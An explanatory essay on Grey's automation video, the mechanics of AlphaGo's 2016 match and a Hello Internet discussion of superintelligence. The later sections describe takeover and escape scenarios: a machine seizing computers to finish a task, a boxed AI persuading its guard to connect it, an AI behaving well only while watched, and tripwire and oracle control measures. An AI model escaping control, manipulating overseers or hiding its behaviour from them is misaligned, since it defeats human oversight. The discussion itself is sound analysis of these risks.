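# CGP Grey and Brady Haran on AlphaGo's 2016 Victory over Lee Sedol

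## Grey's 2014 video and the podcast he shared with Haran

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Go is a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. The result was relevant to an argument the YouTuber CGP Grey had made to a very large audience nineteen months earlier. In his video "Humans Need Not Apply", he argued that machines were about to do to mental work what engines had done to physical work. At the time of the match, Grey also made a podcast, Hello Internet, with the filmmaker Brady Haran.

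Grey is an American who lives in Britain. He studied physics and sociology, taught physics in London and has published explanatory videos since 2010, on subjects such as copyright, the American Electoral College and the difference between London and the City of London. He narrates them over animation and stock footage, and appears as a stick figure with glasses instead of showing his face. Haran, an Australian born in 1976, was a journalist before he came to YouTube, first at a newspaper in Adelaide and then at the BBC in Nottingham. His channels include Periodic Videos, on chemistry, and Numberphile, on mathematics, and his films are often casual interviews with experts.

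Hello Internet ran from January 2014 to February 2020. Roughly twice a month, Grey and Haran talked, usually for an hour and a half to two hours, about their work, technology, flags, plane accidents, books and recent annoyances. The conversation was informal, and they called the tenth episode "Two Dudes Talking". They usually began with listeners' comments on the previous episode, so a subject could come up repeatedly. In September 2015 Grey put the audience at about a quarter of a million downloads an episode. Informal conversation is weaker evidence of what a person thinks than a script he has written and edited, so Grey's argument is best taken from the video.

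### From mechanical muscles to mechanical minds

Grey released the fifteen-minute video "Humans Need Not Apply" on 13 August 2014. He starts with what he calls "mechanical muscles", the machines that took over physical labour, and moves on to "mechanical minds", the software and robots that do mental work. Workers displaced by tractors and engines found other jobs, many of them mental, and most people take comfort from that history. If machines can do mental work too, displaced workers can no longer rely on moving into those jobs.

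Grey uses horses as evidence that things might go badly. He imagines two horses talking in the early 1900s. One worries that cars will leave horses with nothing to do. The other replies that technology has made life easier so far. Horses no longer carry mail from coast to coast or charge into battle, it says, city work is comfortable, and if the car does catch on, there will be new jobs for horses that nobody can yet imagine. The horse population peaked in 1915 and then fell. Grey says that no law of economics promises more and better jobs for horses as technology improves, and that the idea sounds silly. "But swap horses for humans," he adds, "and suddenly people think it sounds about right." A commenter copied out the passage on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and it appears in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply*.

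American figures follow the pattern he describes. According to *More than programming?* (2023), a study of AI's effects on work and skills, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but had dropped to three million by 1960. Anyone who had extrapolated from those sixty years of growth in 1900 would have been wrong. Predictions of doom have a poor record too. The same study cites a warning in a March 1964 memo that technology would soon create mass unemployment, which did not happen. The history of the horses shows only that when technology has kept creating work for some group for a long time, it may not continue to do so.

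Software that learns is Grey's link between machines that help with mental work and machines that replace the people doing it. Vice, which covered the video on the day it came out, described his mechanical minds as bots that can teach themselves things nobody programmed into them. Grey's example, as quoted by Fortune (2014), is the stock market, where "bots that taught themselves to trade stocks" trade with other such bots and make their own decisions about what to buy and sell. He says the floor of the New York Stock Exchange is now "largely a TV set". This example is hard to check because trading firms keep their programs secret, and an outsider cannot tell how much of a program's behaviour its designers wrote and how much came from the data.

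Much of the rest is about cost. Grey introduces Baxter, a general-purpose factory robot from Rethink Robotics that cost less than the average yearly salary. He compares it to the computer of the 1980s, which was clumsy and limited but at the start of a long fall in price. He argues that the real change comes from the last decade's technology getting cheaper and faster, not from the expensive new inventions people watch for. The blogger Jason Kottke, in *Humans need not apply*, reduced the argument to two premises, that technology improves faster than biology can and that "economics always wins". Together they are supposed to make automation inevitable.

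Grey then goes through the kinds of work, of which driving is the worst affected. He counts 3 million driving jobs in the United States and extrapolates to 70 million worldwide, which can only be a rough number. Self-driving cars already existed, and he expected unions to fail if they resisted them. Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry About Our Jobs* describes how he moves on to clerical work, lawyers' paperwork, and diagnosis and treatment by doctors. One of his examples is Watson, IBM's question-answering system.

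The part of the video most relevant to AlphaGo is about abilities that people think of as specially human. Grey picks creativity. He addresses the viewer who feels safe as "a special creative snowflake" and says, "You're not that special." He then reveals that a computer program wrote the background music. Mic also reports that the video includes machines that draw and paint, and machines that beat people at chess. The lines that reporters and viewers quoted don't mention Go or "intuition", meaning the knack of judging a position or a case well without being able to state the rules one follows. The link to intuition came later, with AlphaGo. Chess would have been a poor example of it, because Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined enormous calculating speed with knowledge of the game that people had largely written in by hand.

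Viewers remembered the figure of 45 per cent, which Deane Barker explains in a blog post that shares the video's title, *Humans Need Not Apply*. Near the end of the video, Grey shows a list of occupations ranked by how many people work in them. The only relatively new one, computer programmer, is thirty-third. The thirty-two above it account for 45 per cent of all jobs, and Grey considers them ripe for replacement. He compares this with the Great Depression's unemployment rate of 25 per cent.

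Grey makes two separate claims with that figure. The list is decent evidence that new kinds of work employ few people, since nearly everyone on it does a job that their great-grandparents would have recognised. But it is no evidence that machines can do those jobs, and for that claim Grey has to rely on the robots and programs he showed earlier. His figure is also different from the better-known 47 per cent, which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne reached in 2013 by estimating how likely it was that computers could take over each of about 700 occupations.

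Grey gives no date for his forecast, so no single year's employment figures can refute it. He says mechanical minds will push people out of work "not immediately, not everywhere", but in large enough numbers and soon enough to be a huge problem for a society that has not prepared. He closes by asking what to do when large parts of the population cannot find work through no fault of their own, but he proposes no policy.

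The video had 1.5 million views by 17 August, four days after its release. Fortune called it "disturbingly persuasive". Vice wrote that it made a strong case that almost no job was safe. Vice also noted that the discussion on Reddit had split between utopians and dystopians, and that experts polled by the Pew Research Center were about evenly divided on whether AI would create or destroy jobs.

### Whether people are like horses

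The economist Joshua Gans responded three days later in *The ownership of the machines* (2014), a post on the blog Digitopoly, to which Erik Brynjolfsson, a leading scholar of automation, also contributed. Gans wrote that horses had always been capital rather than labour, so when engines replaced them, one capital good gave way to another. People who had invested in horses lost money, while those who had invested in wheels gained. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that had posted the video earlier that week, shared the critique with its readers.

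Gans did not deny that machines could price people out of work, as they had horses. An owner could keep a horse in work as long as it cost no more than a machine for the same output. As machines improved, horses had to get cheaper to compete, but the cost of feeding them set a floor. A worker's wage also has a floor, set by the law, subsistence or a better offer elsewhere. A robot displaces the worker if it does the job better and the worker produces too little to be worth hiring even at that wage.

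Gans thought people differ from horses because they are also customers. If displaced workers have no money, whoever owns the robots loses sales, so he expected democratic governments to transfer income, since both business and consumers would want it. He also questioned the assumption that employers would own the robots. A worker without a robot earns nothing, but an employer without one can hire a worker who brings a robot and still keep part of the gain, so the worker has reason to bid more for it. His example is the washing machine, which usually ended up belonging to the person who had done the household's washing by hand. Readers replied under the post that workers with no savings could not afford to bid, however strong their reason, and that each firm would prefer the others to pay for keeping customers solvent.

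Grey's video had already answered the claim that displaced workers will always find something else. Horses did not stop working because they "got lazy as a species", he says in it; they became unemployable, and the hopeful horse's faith in jobs nobody can yet imagine did not prevent that. The video does not address the point about customers, though Grey's closing question about what to do with unemployable people suggests that he and Gans were closer on this than the tone of either suggests. The point about capital seems weaker than it first looks. One commenter on HN Theater remarked that it makes no difference whether a creature is paid in oats or wages if a machine can do the same work for less.

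A better objection, also from those comments, is that horses have only a handful of uses, while people can learn almost anything. This is true, and it explains why two centuries of machinery left so few people permanently out of work. But adaptability protects workers only as long as machines are worse than people at something employers value. Gans thought they still were. He granted that routine jobs were at risk but saw no sign that "the higher cognitive bits" were in trouble, though as a self-described technology optimist he added, "who knows?"

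### Know-how that nobody can write down

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained why he thought people would keep doing those parts of work in a paper called "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth". He presented it later that August at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The paper made the strongest case that year against the video's conclusion, although Autor was not writing about the video.

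He started from an older definition, in which a task is routine if machines can do it by "following explicit programmed rules". *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), a later study of the Oxford estimate, quotes that phrase from work Autor had done with Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Bookkeeping and much assembly-line work are routine in this sense, because somebody can write down the procedure for a machine to follow.

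People can't fully explain many of their skills. They can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognise a bird from a glimpse without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, observing in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor argued that if programmers must state the rules of a task before a computer can perform it, then tasks whose rules nobody can state will resist automation, however fast computers become. These include physical jobs that require dexterity and adaptability, such as cleaning and cooking, and professional jobs that require judgement. Autor also argued that computers make such work more valuable, because automating calculation leaves more for people with judgement to do. Doctors, for example, are still needed when test results improve.

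This argument depends entirely on the assumption that somebody must first state the rules, but a program that learns from examples doesn't need stated rules. Its designers supply many cases, each with the right answer, and a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers whenever its answer is wrong. After enough adjustments, it may get new cases right as well. Nobody has written down what makes an answer correct, and very often nobody could. Grey had this kind of software in mind when he spoke of bots that teach themselves, and it allows his view and Autor's to be compared on a question of fact.

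Autor addressed the difficulty in the paper. He described machine learning as one of two ways engineers get round the paradox. The other is to simplify the surroundings until the task becomes routine, as when a warehouse is laid out to suit robots. But he found the results of learning programs sometimes uncannily good, usually mediocre and occasionally baffling, which was a fair description in 2014. He also thought the programs might continue to miss the exceptions that matter most.

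A test of this disagreement would need a task that experts perform by feel, a clear way to judge who did it better, and one of the best human experts as the opponent. A win by a learning program would show that tacit knowledge is not a barrier in itself. It would show less about cleaners or doctors, because their work has no agreed score and they cannot practise on millions of cases where mistakes harm no one.

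## How AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol

Go fits that description, and its rules are short. Two players take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points where the grid lines cross. Stones never move, but a player captures a stone or a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. No move may recreate an earlier position. At the end, each player adds up the empty points they have surrounded and the stones they have captured, and the higher total wins. White gets some extra points to compensate for moving second.

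### Why Go seemed to need intuition

A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. These figures come from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper that introduced AlphaGo. Multiplying 250 by itself 150 times gives a number with about 360 digits, so no computer can examine every possible game.

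Chess is also too large to search completely, so chess programs look some moves ahead and score the position they reach. Adding up the value of each side's pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. This doesn't work in Go, because all stones are worth the same. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver* that strong players rarely capture anything, so both sides usually have about the same number of stones on the board. Who is winning depends on where territory will eventually form, perhaps hundreds of moves later.

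Good players can judge this, but they can't explain how. In a lecture at Oxford two weeks before the match, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that great Go players asked to explain a move often say "it felt right", whereas chess players give the calculation. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes a top player who is sure of the right move without knowing why: "I just see it." Programmers therefore had no rules to copy. In 2000, according to Silver, the strongest Go program lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

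Go programs improved after 2006, when they began to judge a position by playing it out to the end many times, largely at random, and counting the wins. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, took them to the level of strong amateurs, where they stalled. Experts' forecasts reflected this limit. In The New York Times' *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army* (2016), the writer recalled arguing in the Times after Deep Blue's 1997 victory that people would long remain the champions at Go. Silver and colleagues wrote that a win over a professional had seemed at least ten years away. Hassabis said that leading programmers of rival Go programs still held this view in 2015.

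### Learning which moves to consider and who is winning

DeepMind used neural networks, programs made of many simple units with adjustable connections, to supply the judgement that nobody could write down as rules. One of them, the policy network, takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, with the human player's move as the right answer. On a separate set of a million positions, it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. The best result from other research groups was 44 per cent.

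A program that only copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are. DeepMind therefore made a copy of the network and had it play more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves slightly more probable and the loser's slightly less. After a day of this training, the new network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an amateur-level program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

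The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, but it memorised their results instead of learning to judge new positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so millions of positions from thousands of games contain far less information than millions of unrelated positions would. DeepMind solved this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on one position from each. The value network's error on new positions was then almost as low as its error on the training positions.

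### How the search promotes an unlikely move

AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. It runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that have tried the move. The constant c, which DeepMind set at 5, controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves the policy network favours, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

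When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a much faster but cruder program plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo uses the average of the two results to update Q for every move on the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only moves A and B matter. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.01. Simulations through A average 0.10, equivalent to a 55 per cent chance of winning. B is much better, and simulations through it would average 0.60, or an 80 per cent chance. But B's Q is 0 until the search first tries it, because the search starts with no results for B.

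| Simulations so far | Tries of A | Tries of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.655 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| 101 | 100 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.851 |

A's score is higher at first, but its bonus shrinks while B's slowly grows. After 100 simulations B's score is slightly higher, so the search tries B, gets a good result and returns to it. After about 250 simulations B has had more tries than A, and after 1,000 it has had roughly three-quarters of the total. AlphaGo plays B, whereas the policy network alone would have played A.

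This search uses the original policy network, trained on human games. DeepMind found that it worked better in the search than the stronger self-trained version, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play still contributed through the value network.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo first played a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, behind closed doors in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games with shorter time limits, but both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

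Lee was a much stronger player than Fan. Hassabis said in Oxford that, going by their ratings, Lee would beat Fan about 97 per cent of the time. Silver and Hassabis (2016) quoted Lee in *AlphaGo* as saying, "I am confident that I can win." Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Silver predicted that AlphaGo would win 4–1. He knew from tests that in about one game in five it developed what the team called a delusion, misjudging the position for tens of moves.

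The match began in Seoul on 9 March 2016, with a prize of a million dollars. AlphaGo won the first game. According to *AlphaGo*, a set of University of Alberta course notes, Lee tried an unusual move early in that game to throw the program off, but it backfired.

In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it from above. Players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Silver recalled that some people thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. The move turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won again.

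In a post after the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. The policy network learned to make this kind of prediction from human games. The figure measures how unusual the move was, but not how good it was. A program that only imitated people would almost never have played it.

AlphaGo secured the match on 12 March by winning the third game in 176 moves. Lee was behind when he started a complicated fight over repeated captures. Earlier programs had handled this kind of position badly, but AlphaGo dealt with it correctly.

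Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo was in a strong position until Lee played move 78 in the middle of the board. Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that Michael Redmond, an American professional who was commentating, called the move "really brilliant". AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won after 180 moves. Google also put the chance of a human playing this move at one in 10,000. Such a move could cause trouble because the search formula gives a very small bonus to a move with a very low probability, so the search may spend little time on it before the opponent plays it. Silver said that AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's sequence and then fell into one of its delusions.

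The last game, on 15 March, was close and lasted 280 moves. AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, and DeepMind's team was convinced that the program was misjudging the position again. They realised only in the last few moves that it was winning. Lee resigned, and the match ended 4–1.

### Intuition, calculation and Polanyi's paradox

DeepMind itself described AlphaGo in terms of intuition. Hassabis said in Oxford that the challenge was to replicate the intuition people use in Go, and that the neural networks handled this while the search did the planning. Silver later recalled that many people believed a program would need "something akin to human intuition" to succeed.

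The word "intuition" fits the networks reasonably well if it means good judgement without stated rules. They evaluate a position in a few thousandths of a second, using millions of numbers that nobody can translate into advice for a Go player. The tree search is calculation in the ordinary sense, since it tries moves, averages the results and compares them. However, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

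AlphaGo needed both its neural networks and search. Without search, the networks played about as well as the strongest earlier programs, which were no match for professionals. Those programs searched extensively but were much worse at judging positions and moves. Move 37 is therefore a poor example of intuition replacing calculation. The policy network rated it as a move a person was unlikely to play, and AlphaGo chose it because of the search results, which also depended on the value network's learned evaluations.

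Many people thought the result mattered well beyond Go. With the score at 3–1, a columnist wrote in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* that AlphaGo's methods had "startling implications for the future of machine intelligence". The day after the last game, The New York Times published *Where Computers Defeat Humans, and Where They Can't* (2016) by Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who had contributed to the Digitopoly post about Grey's video. They argued that AlphaGo had overcome Polanyi's paradox, the problem that people know more than they can tell. No human can explain how to play Go at the highest level, but AlphaGo had learned to play that well from examples and practice. McAfee and Brynjolfsson wrote that the same approach was being used in speech recognition, fraud detection, radiology and pathology.

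McAfee and Brynjolfsson went too far in writing that systems like AlphaGo "don't rely on human knowledge about the task at hand". AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games, and its programmers also gave its networks some useful facts about each position, such as how many stones a move would capture. McAfee and Brynjolfsson's main point still holds, because AlphaGo did not need strong players to explain how they chose their moves.

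The comparison with medicine holds for only part of AlphaGo's training. A hospital can supply scans with the correct diagnoses, much as the Go server supplied positions with the moves that people had played, but a hospital has no equivalent of self-play.

Google's post said that AlphaGo's ability to find moves people would not consider had "huge potential" in other fields, but that machines were still a long way from learning the full range of human intellectual tasks. According to the University of Alberta's notes, even changing the number of points that White receives for moving second would have required retraining all of AlphaGo's networks.

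## What Grey and Haran said about the match

It is unclear which episode of Hello Internet contains Grey and Haran's discussion of AlphaGo's victory, and no record of what they said has been found. Wikipedia's *Hello Internet* lists three episodes in the five weeks or so after the last game: no. 59, "Consumed by Donkey Kong", on 26 March 2016, no. 60, "The Beautiful Game", on 30 March, and no. 61, "Tesla and King Tut", on 20 April. Podpedia's *H.I. No. 59* dates that episode to 23 March and reproduces its official description, which mentions copyright, Haran's travels and video games. The description in Podpedia's *H.I. No. 61* mentions the Tesla Model 3, vandalism of Wikipedia and working for free. Neither description mentions AlphaGo, but a one-sentence summary of a conversation of about two hours could have left it out.

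The hosts had talked about AI for nearly an hour in episode 52, "20,000 Years of Torment", released on 30 November 2015. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then, but DeepMind did not announce the win until January 2016, so neither host could have had it in mind. The automatic transcript, Hello Internet's *H.I. #52*, doesn't name the speakers, but they often address each other by name or mention their own work, which usually shows who is talking.

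### Why Grey changed his mind

Grey brought up the subject because of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. He had read it months earlier and kept thinking about it. He said he had been a technological optimist for most of his life, expecting "nothing but sunshine and rainbows ahead". He enjoyed the Terminator films but dismissed anyone who took them seriously. He assumed that people would either merge with intelligent machines or build them to be helpful. The book persuaded him, "somewhat against my will", that AI, like an asteroid, could threaten humanity's existence, though he said he had preferred his old opinion.

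Grey used "AI" to mean a general-purpose intelligence that could go beyond its instructions and surprise its makers, as a child surprises its parents. Some of AlphaGo's moves surprised even DeepMind's team, but it could only play Go, so it meets only half of this definition. The argument about jobs in "Humans Need Not Apply" requires only programs that do particular jobs well or cheaply, so AlphaGo is more direct evidence for that argument than for the one about danger that Grey made on the podcast. He mentioned the video only once in the conversation, in passing, while talking about brain simulation.

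He argues that people can build a machine smarter than themselves, so somebody eventually will. He thinks nobody will be able to control it and most of the goals it might pursue would turn out badly for people, so building it will probably end in disaster.

Grey did not defend the first premise, which he said took up about the first third of Bostrom's book. He admired how Bostrom followed his assumptions to their conclusions without metaphors, and apologised for needing one himself. He imagined that gorillas had deliberately created humans. Gorillas now live in zoos and have no say in what happens to the planet, and he thought people might end up in the same position. At best, people would be "riding along" with something they didn't understand.

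The gorilla comparison leaves out that the people who build a machine have at least some influence over its goals, whereas gorillas had no part in deciding what humans would want. Grey answered that it is very hard to state exactly what you want, and that people don't agree on what they want anyway. He added that the team that builds the first such machine may not be one that anybody else would have chosen. These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they don't show that every attempt must fail.

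Haran pointed out that Grey was not alone, since prominent people had recently signed a petition against military uses of AI. Grey's worry was different from the petition's, because he feared machines that nobody could control, and a weapon can be dangerous because it does exactly what its owner wants. He gave Elon Musk as a closer example. Musk had praised Bostrom's book and put about ten million dollars into research on what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to get useful work from a machine smarter than people without it destroying them.

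### Whether the machine has to want anything

Haran could accept that a computer might think faster and know more than people. But people who gain power often want more of it, and his first question was whether a machine would also need something like will or desire before it became dangerous.

Grey replied that things can act as if they have desires without having any. Germs consume resources and copy themselves, so people speak loosely of what germs want, but germs have no thoughts. He then described a general-purpose machine whose owner asks it to prove a mathematical theorem. Its computer is too slow, so it takes over other computers. When those aren't enough, it takes over factories to make more. If the problem has no solution, the machine never stops, and it eventually uses up the whole planet, leaving no one alive.

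Haran said he felt a little affection for this computer, desperately trying to do its mathematics. He then accepted the answer to his question and restated it. What he had called desire could be just an instruction, he said, and people would interpret it as a will although the machine was only doing what it had been told. Grey agreed.

The reply refutes the idea that only a conscious or greedy machine could be dangerous, but a goal alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. AlphaGo had a goal, winning, and pursued it better than almost any person could. But it could only make legal moves in Go, so it could not seize another computer to improve its chances. Grey's example also requires a machine that understands the world outside its problem, can act there and has no instruction that makes it stop. He had assumed the understanding by calling the machine general-purpose. He and Haran next argued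 about whether it could also get the means to act.

### Keeping the machine in a box

Bostrom considers whether researchers could work safely in an underground laboratory with no internet connection, inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals). Grey said Bostrom thought even this could go disastrously wrong. One reason is that a machine is only useful if somebody talks to it. Grey asked Haran to imagine being that person, and asked whether he could refuse forever if the machine sent him messages to try to get him to connect it to the internet.

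Haran thought he could. He also asked why the designers couldn't build a machine that was incapable of going online. Grey said that the machine might persuade a person to connect it, however well its designers had isolated it. Everyone he had asked had been as confident as Haran, and he thought they were all wrong. He compared containing the machine to trying to outsmart "a near God in the computer", and to gorillas building a cage to hold a human. He said the machine could trick anybody, including him.

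Haran did not accept this. He said being smarter was not enough in itself, because many people were already smarter than he was and they couldn't get him to do whatever they liked. "There are still limits," he said. He allowed that it might be different if he were like an ant compared with the machine.

Grey answered that a single lapse would lose the whole game. He also thought the gap between people and machines could become very wide very quickly. People were developing programs that partly write themselves, and a program that learned to improve itself might keep doing so. The difference between the smartest and the least intelligent person looks enormous to people, but it may be small compared with the difference between any person and such a machine.

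A simple calculation supports the point about a single lapse. If a guard has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each attempt at persuasion, and the attempts are independent, the chance of resisting a hundred of them is only about 37 per cent. But this assumes that every attempt has some chance of working. Haran thought some requests had no chance, however clever the person making them, and Grey offered only comparisons against this view. In Haran's favour, an expert at Go can't persuade an opponent to accept an illegal move. But ordinary fraudsters regularly get careful people to do things they had resolved never to do, so Haran's confidence in himself is hard to share.

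AlphaGo, which learned partly through self-play, went from beating Fan to beating Lee in five months. That is fast progress, but engineers designed and ran the training. Grey's argument depends on programs getting better at designing programs, and playing better Go did not make AlphaGo better at that.

Haran also objected that even if the machine got online, people could disconnect the internet or, as a last resort, turn off the electricity. He called this humanity's "get out of jail free card". Grey replied that so much now depends on the internet that shutting it down would be almost like cutting off the power. He guessed that at least a billion people would die if the electricity went off for a month. The Hoover Dam also came up as an example of a power station so automated that shutting it down is difficult.

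These replies show that playing the card would do terrible harm, but not that it would fail. Haran was talking about an emergency in which robots were already killing people in the streets, and if the alternative is extinction, even Grey's billion deaths might be the lesser harm. Nobody would need to shut down a whole country to stop one suspicious machine in a laboratory. Grey's case is strongest if the machine spreads before anyone notices, so it again depends on how fast the machine could improve and whether it would hide what it was doing.

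Haran also noticed that researchers weren't working in Faraday cages. Grey agreed and said part of his concern was that they were working on ordinary laptops connected to the internet. He suggested that governments treat AI research more like research on smallpox, which only a few laboratories may keep, under strict conditions. This suggestion fits oddly with his belief that no box would hold the machine, but it makes more sense as a way to delay the danger or reduce the number of people who could cause it.

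### Whether the box would be a prison

Grey then raised a worry that he said was not in the book. He imagined that researchers had solved the control problem and kept an extremely intelligent machine in a box to answer questions about cancer or the economy. "Feels like slavery to me," he said. If the machine thought much faster than people, it might experience the wait between questions as thousands of years.

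Haran objected that "conscious" and "suffering" were emotive words, and asked whether intelligence and consciousness were the same thing. Grey thought that a machine able to answer such general questions would probably be conscious, because intelligent animals seem to have some awareness of their own existence. If the machine said it was suffering, and nobody had programmed it to say so, he would be inclined to believe it, though he recognized that the claim might be a trick to get out.

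Haran said that an attempt to escape would be a clue that something conscious was there, but nothing had convinced him that a computer could become conscious. Search engines had become much better at understanding questions, he said, and they seemed no closer to consciousness. Grey used search engines to support his own side, since they answer questions and nobody thinks they are conscious. The example supports Haran better, because it shows that a machine can become more useful without any sign of consciousness, which is a reason to doubt that the machine in the box must be conscious.

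Grey's position here is also hard to reconcile with what he had said about desire. Earlier, he had described a general-purpose intelligence that destroyed the world over a theorem and needn't have been conscious. Now he said that a general-purpose machine would probably be conscious, while one solving a mathematical problem might not be, because it was simple. If the germ comparison is right, Haran's clue is weak too, because a machine with no feelings could try to escape just to help it finish its task.

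Grey tried again with brain simulation. He said several projects were trying to map the connections between the cells of a brain and reproduce them in software. He recalled a simulated rat brain that ran at about a hundredth of normal speed, though he wasn't sure of the details. He argued that if consciousness comes from brain cells firing, software that reproduces the pattern of firing should be conscious too, and asked Haran what he thought.

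Haran first asked whose brain they would copy, since everyone's connections are different and change from second to second. Then he admitted that the argument was hard to resist. If someone made a perfect copy of his brain and switched it on, either it was conscious or he had to say he had something magical in him, such as a spirit. He didn't think that was a strong argument.

Grey pointed out that Haran had conceded too much. Consciousness might depend on some property of living tissue that software lacks, and someone could think so without believing in spirits. This is a gap in the argument for simulation, because copying the pattern of a process doesn't always reproduce its effects. A computer model of a storm, for instance, doesn't make anything wet. Grey and Haran left open whether consciousness is more like rain or more like arithmetic, which is the same whatever does it. Grey's instinct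 was to believe a simulated brain if it said it was conscious.

He concluded that people would have to either release something that might end humanity or imprison something that might suffer more than any animal could. The hosts agreed that the only way to avoid this choice was not to build the machine, but that people would build it anyway because it was "the Mount Everest of computers".

### How worried Grey was

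By this stage Haran had moved some way towards Grey's view. He described himself as less progressive in his thinking and naturally harder to persuade, but told Grey that "everything you say makes sense". He added that if it was going to happen, it would probably happen soon. He then asked whether Grey was actually worried, or whether this was an interesting topic that the next generation could deal with.

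Grey compared the danger from AI with that of an asteroid. He would vote to fund a defence against asteroids, but he didn't feel that anyone had to build it today. AI felt to him like a "within my lifetime kind of problem", and he could see no equivalent defence against it. He had concluded that the control problem was unsolvable, because the kind of machine he feared was "almost by definition" beyond control.

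Haran asked how people were trying to solve the problem, and whether they were considering hardware or rules written into the program. "The weapons are all pitiful," Grey said. One was an oracle, an isolated machine that only answers questions. Another was a tripwire, which would erase the machine as soon as it tried to use a network connection. People might get brief use out of one machine after another before each was erased, but the tripwire would have to work every time. Grey also doubted that programmers could write rules to restrain something smarter than they were, because they would never think of every case. And if one team restrained its machine, another might build one without restraints that overtook it. He credited this last point to Bostrom.

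The objection about rules is similar to Polanyi's paradox, and the way AlphaGo got around the paradox suggests a reply. People might in principle teach a machine their values through examples, so control may be possible even though nobody can write complete rules. But human values can't be scored like a game of Go, and a machine that behaved well while people were watching might have learned something other than what they intended.

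Calling the problem unsolvable "by definition" doesn't settle it either. A machine defined as uncontrollable can't be controlled, but that leaves open whether every machine smarter than people would be uncontrollable. Musk's money would have been wasted if Grey was right.

Haran wanted to know how humans would die. Grey thought they would most likely die by accident, as ants and worms do when people dig a city's foundations. A machine might need oxygen atoms for some project and take them from the air without considering the people breathing it. Haran wondered whether people might survive like rats in a house, with robots working around them. Grey thought they might for a while, if they were lucky.

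The episode's title comes from the outcome that frightened Grey most, in which somebody leaves a program running in a laboratory overnight and it becomes conscious. It experiences 20,000 years of isolation before anyone turns on the lights, and by morning it is insane and hates people. Grey called this "extraordinarily unlikely". He thought accidental death would be a relief in comparison, because a malicious machine with enough power could keep people alive to torment them.

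Finally, Haran asked whether he should read the book. Grey said that when he started it, he couldn't tell whether the author was "a genius or just a raving lunatic". He advised anyone who already believed such machines were possible to begin at chapter eight.

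## How the claim has fared since 2016

Six months after the match, Grey and Haran returned to the problem of a machine that persuades someone to let it out. *Ex_Machina* (17 September 2016), the 69th episode of their podcast Hello Internet, closes with a long discussion of the film of that name. In the film, the billionaire Nathan brings Caleb, a young programmer, to his remote house to test Ava, a robot with a woman's face that he keeps behind glass. Ava flirts with Caleb, gets him to disable the locks and leaves him trapped in the house.

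Grey thought Caleb's mistake was to treat Ava as a woman. He suggested imagining a super-intelligent crab behind the glass, which might have thoughts and feelings but not human ones. Haran replied that the film is open about this, because Caleb asks Nathan early on why he made the robot so attractive, and then falls for it anyway. In 2015 Haran had been confident he could refuse to connect a machine to the internet. Now he took the film's message to be that clever machines will play on everyone's weaknesses, and he did not dispute it.

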